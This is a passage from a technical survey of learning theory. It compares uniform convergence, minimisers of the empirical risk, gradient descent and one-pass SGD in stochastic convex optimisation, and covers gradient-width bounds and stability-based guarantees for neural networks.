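They apply this to linear regression with more features than examples, where the smallest weight vector that fits the data exactly can still predict well. Uniform convergence fails here too, because over any collection of samples with probability above 2/3, the largest gap between population and empirical risk does not settle below 1.5 times the variance of the label noise. It does work for their surrogate, the model that the same procedure would have learned from noiseless labels. They acknowledge that this defence is partial, because uniform convergence explains only the surrogate's share of the gap.

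*Uniform Convergence of Interpolators* (Koehler, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) applies uniform convergence only to predictors that fit the given sample exactly. That avoids step 1, because a classifier that gets S′ wrong is not in the class when S′ is the sample. For linear regression with Gaussian data, the paper's bound recovers the known result that the exact fit with the smallest norm can predict as well as the true coefficients. This reply does carry over to gradients. At an exact fit the empirical gradient of the squared loss is zero, so the gap is the length of the population gradient, which is at most √(2λ·excess risk), where λ is the largest eigenvalue of the feature covariance.

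*On the Generalization Mystery in Deep Learning* (2022) argues that uniform convergence is necessary for learning under every distribution, but that a particular algorithm could still succeed on a particular distribution for reasons uniform convergence cannot capture. This responds to some readers' objection that uniform convergence is known to be necessary for learnability.

### Convex problems that one pass of SGD solves

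In stochastic convex optimisation, the separation between uniform convergence and learning is proven, and its rates are known. Here, every per-example loss is convex with gradients of length at most 1, the parameter set is the unit ball, and the goal is an excess risk of at most η.

For one pass of SGD, let gₖ be the gradient on the k-th example and h the step size. Projecting back onto the ball never increases the distance to the best parameter θ\*, so

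‖θₖ₊₁ − θ\*‖² ≤ ‖θₖ − θ\*‖² − 2h⟨gₖ, θₖ − θ\*⟩ + h².

The k-th example is new, so gₖ has mean ∇R(θₖ), and by convexity the inner product has mean at least R(θₖ) − R(θ\*). Summing over n steps from θ₀ = 0 shows that the average excess risk of the iterates is at most 1/(2hn) + h/2, and the excess risk of their average is no larger. With h = 1/√n this bound is 1/√n, which does not depend on p or G.

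Other approaches to the same goal do depend on p. For uniform convergence of the risk, *Sample Complexity of Stochastic Optimization with Integer Variables* (2026) proves an upper bound that matches Feldman's lower bound of order p/η², with no extra logarithm. Feldman also proved that some minimisers of the empirical risk fail with fewer than p/η + 1/η² examples. *The Sample Complexity Of ERMs In Stochastic Convex Optimization* (Carmon, Livni and Yehudayoff, 2023) shows that this many examples are enough for every minimiser, up to a logarithm.

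The proof shows why the factor 1/η disappears. It assumes ∇R(θ\*) = 0 and subtracts from each loss its tangent at θ\*. The remainder is never negative, and its mean at θ is the excess risk at θ. For a nonnegative quantity, distinguishing a mean of η from a mean of 2η takes about 1/η examples, whereas distinguishing a coin with bias ½ − η from one with bias ½ + η takes about 1/η². Using a net multiplies the 1/η by p. The tangents involve only the gradient at the single point θ\*, so controlling their error takes about 1/η² examples, with no factor of p.

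Full-batch gradient descent can be as bad as the worst minimiser. Amir, Koren and Livni (2021), in *SGD Generalizes Better Than GD (And Regularization Doesn't Help)*, first showed that it can overfit badly when run for the number of steps that suffices for SGD. Their example has dimension exponential in n, which gives a lower bound of order log p on the sample size needed. *The Dimension Strikes Back with Gradients* improved this bound to √p, and Livni (2024), in *The Sample Complexity of Gradient Descent in Stochastic Convex Optimization*, raised it to p. After n steps of size 1/√n, the excess risk can be of order p/n + 1/√n.

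The lower bounds add a term to Feldman's loss that steers the iterates towards a parameter with low loss on the sample but not on the population. This works because the first full-batch gradient contains information about all n examples. One-pass SGD has not yet processed the examples needed to identify that parameter.

| Route to excess risk η | Order of n, up to logarithms | p = 10⁹, η = 0.01 |
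|---|---|---|
| Uniform convergence of the risk | p/η² | 10¹³ |
| Any minimiser of the empirical risk | p/η + 1/η² | 10¹¹ |
| Gradient descent, n steps of size 1/√n | p/η + 1/η² | 10¹¹ |
| Minimiser with a penalty (α/2)‖θ‖², α of order 1/√n | 1/η² | 10⁴ |
| One pass of SGD | 1/η² | 10⁴ |

These are worst cases over all convex losses with bounded gradients. Gradient descent can also reach 1/η² by taking about n² steps of size n^(−3/2), but Amir and colleagues proved that fewer steps are not enough in general.

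These failures also apply to gradients. A convex R on the unit ball satisfies gradient domination with a = 1 and μ = 2, so if an algorithm ends with excess risk 0.1, the population gradient at its output has norm at least 0.05. Uniform convergence can fail even for smooth losses, as Feldman's example shows, but the hard examples for gradient descent need gradients that change abruptly. Livni left open what happens with smooth losses when the number of steps times the step size exceeds n.

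SGD can lose its advantage as soon as it reuses data. Vansover-Hager, Koren and Livni (2025), in *Rapid Overfitting of Multi-Pass Stochastic Gradient Descent in Stochastic Convex Optimization*, proved that with step size h of order 1/√n, the best choice for one pass, a second pass can raise the excess risk from order 1/√n to a constant. They also showed that after one pass the training loss can be far from its minimum while the test loss is nearly optimal. A small gap between training and test loss therefore cannot explain why one-pass SGD works.

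One alternative explanation for why deep learning generalises is that most parameters that fit the data also generalise, so the choice of algorithm hardly matters. *All ERMs Can Fail in Stochastic Convex Optimization* (Burla and Livni, 2026) constructs a convex problem in 6n dimensions where this is false. With probability at least one half, the empirical risk has a unique minimiser, and every parameter whose empirical risk is within order n^(−3/2) of the minimum has constant excess risk. SGD still learns that problem in one pass. For matrix factorisation, a simple kind of neural network, *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (2025) proves that in some cases randomly drawn parameters that fit the data generalise worse than those found by gradient descent. Neither result shows that typical problems behave this way.

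### Counting gradients instead of parameters

One repair keeps the uniform gradient bound but measures the set of gradients instead of the set of parameters. Banerjee, Li and Zhou (2025), in *Loss Gradient Gaussian Width based Generalization and Optimization Guarantees*, stack the n per-example gradients at θ into one vector with np coordinates:

ξ̂(θ) = (1/√n)·(∇ℓ(θ; z₁), …, ∇ℓ(θ; zₙ)).

The *loss gradient Gaussian width* is

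w = E sup ⟨ξ̂(θ), g⟩,

where g is a standard Gaussian vector with np coordinates and the supremum is over the parameter set. It measures how well some θ can line up the gradients with random noise. If the gradients do not depend on θ, as in Nagarajan and Kolter's linear training loss, w is 0. If the stacked vectors lie in a k-dimensional subspace and no gradient is longer than M, w is at most M√k. For a smooth loss, w never exceeds rL√p.

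The width w enters the bound through chaining. If each example's gradient is multiplied by a random sign, then moving from θ to θ′ changes the average of the signed gradients by a vector whose length has sub-Gaussian tails on the scale ‖ξ̂(θ) − ξ̂(θ′)‖/√n. Chaining can therefore use distances between stacked gradients instead of distances between parameters, and a theorem of Talagrand bounds the resulting sum by a constant times w. The expected G is then of order (M + w)/√n, and parameters that all produce the same gradients count only once.

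Banerjee and colleagues study gradient descent that reuses its sample. They bound the difference between empirical and population gradients along the path by the width, with factors that grow only logarithmically in the number of steps and in the number of parameters p, where log p is about 21 for a billion parameters.

They assume gradient domination to get from gradients to risk, and they checked this assumption on a residual network, a fully connected network and a convolutional network by plotting the ratio of the loss to ‖∇R‖ᵃ during training. This ratio treats the lowest possible loss as zero. With a = 1, it stayed below 5 for all three networks. With a = 2, it stayed below 1 for some models but exceeded 100 for ResNet18, an 18-layer residual network, on CIFAR-10. With a = 1 and a constant of 5, a population gradient norm of at most 0.02 guarantees an excess risk of at most 0.1. If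 the constant for a = 2 were exactly 100, a norm of at most 0.032 would be enough, so the large constant does not by itself make a = 2 the worse choice.

The width w has not been measured. Banerjee and colleagues assume it is small, because other experiments found that few gradient entries are large and that gradients lie close to a low-dimensional subspace. But those findings are about individual gradients, whereas w depends on how all n gradients can vary together over the parameter set.

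The theorems for deep networks bound the Gaussian width for a single example in terms of the Gaussian width of the second-to-last layer's outputs. This bound is smaller when that layer is narrow and the earlier layers are wide. That alone does not make G small, because the width for n examples can be as large as √n times the average single-example width, and dividing by √n then leaves a bound that does not shrink as n grows. A useful guarantee needs w well below √n, which has to come from the n gradients constraining one another.

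### Bounding only the trained model

Algorithmic stability avoids the supremum. If swapping one training example changes the trained model's loss on any example by at most b, the expected difference between test and training risk is at most b.

For gradient descent on a smooth convex loss with small steps, b is easy to bound. Taking a step with the same gradient function never moves two parameters further apart, so only the swapped example separates the two runs, by at most 2hM/n per step. After K steps the parameters are at most 2hKM/n apart and the losses differ by at most 2hKM²/n. With M = 1, hK = 100 and n = 10,000, the bound on the loss difference is 0.02 for any p. The gradients at the two parameters differ by at most L times the distance between the parameters, so the same calculation bounds the gradient gap at the trained model, up to constants and an extra term of order M/√n.

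A network's loss is not convex in its weights, but similar proofs work while the weights stay close enough to their initial values. The network then behaves nearly like a linear model on fixed random features, the *neural tangent kernel* regime. Taheri, Thrampoulidis and Mazumdar (2024), in *Sharper Guarantees for Learning Neural Network Classifiers with Gradient Methods*, assume that these features separate the classes with margin γ. For deep networks with smooth activations, they bound the test loss by order 1/(γ²n), times a factor exponential in depth. The comparable bound from Rademacher complexity is of order √(width/n)/γ², which grows with width. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Optimization, Generalization and Differential Privacy Bounds for Gradient Descent on Kolmogorov–Arnold Networks*, prove a rate of 1/(γ⁴n) for two-layer networks with learnable functions on their connections.

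A related approach compares the network with a kernel method. *Minimax-Optimal Generalization Bounds for Smooth Deep Neural Networks* (2026) uses this comparison to show that wide, smooth networks trained by gradient descent or SGD learn at the best possible rate for the corresponding kernel problem, up to logarithmic factors. The proof requires the width to grow polynomially with n, so having more parameters helps.

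Guarantees limited to the kernel regime can require more examples than necessary. In the XOR problem, where the label depends on the product of two of d input coordinates, these guarantees need about d² examples. Taheri and colleagues show that a small network learns this problem from about d examples when trained by SGD with a very large step size, which takes the weights far from their initial values.
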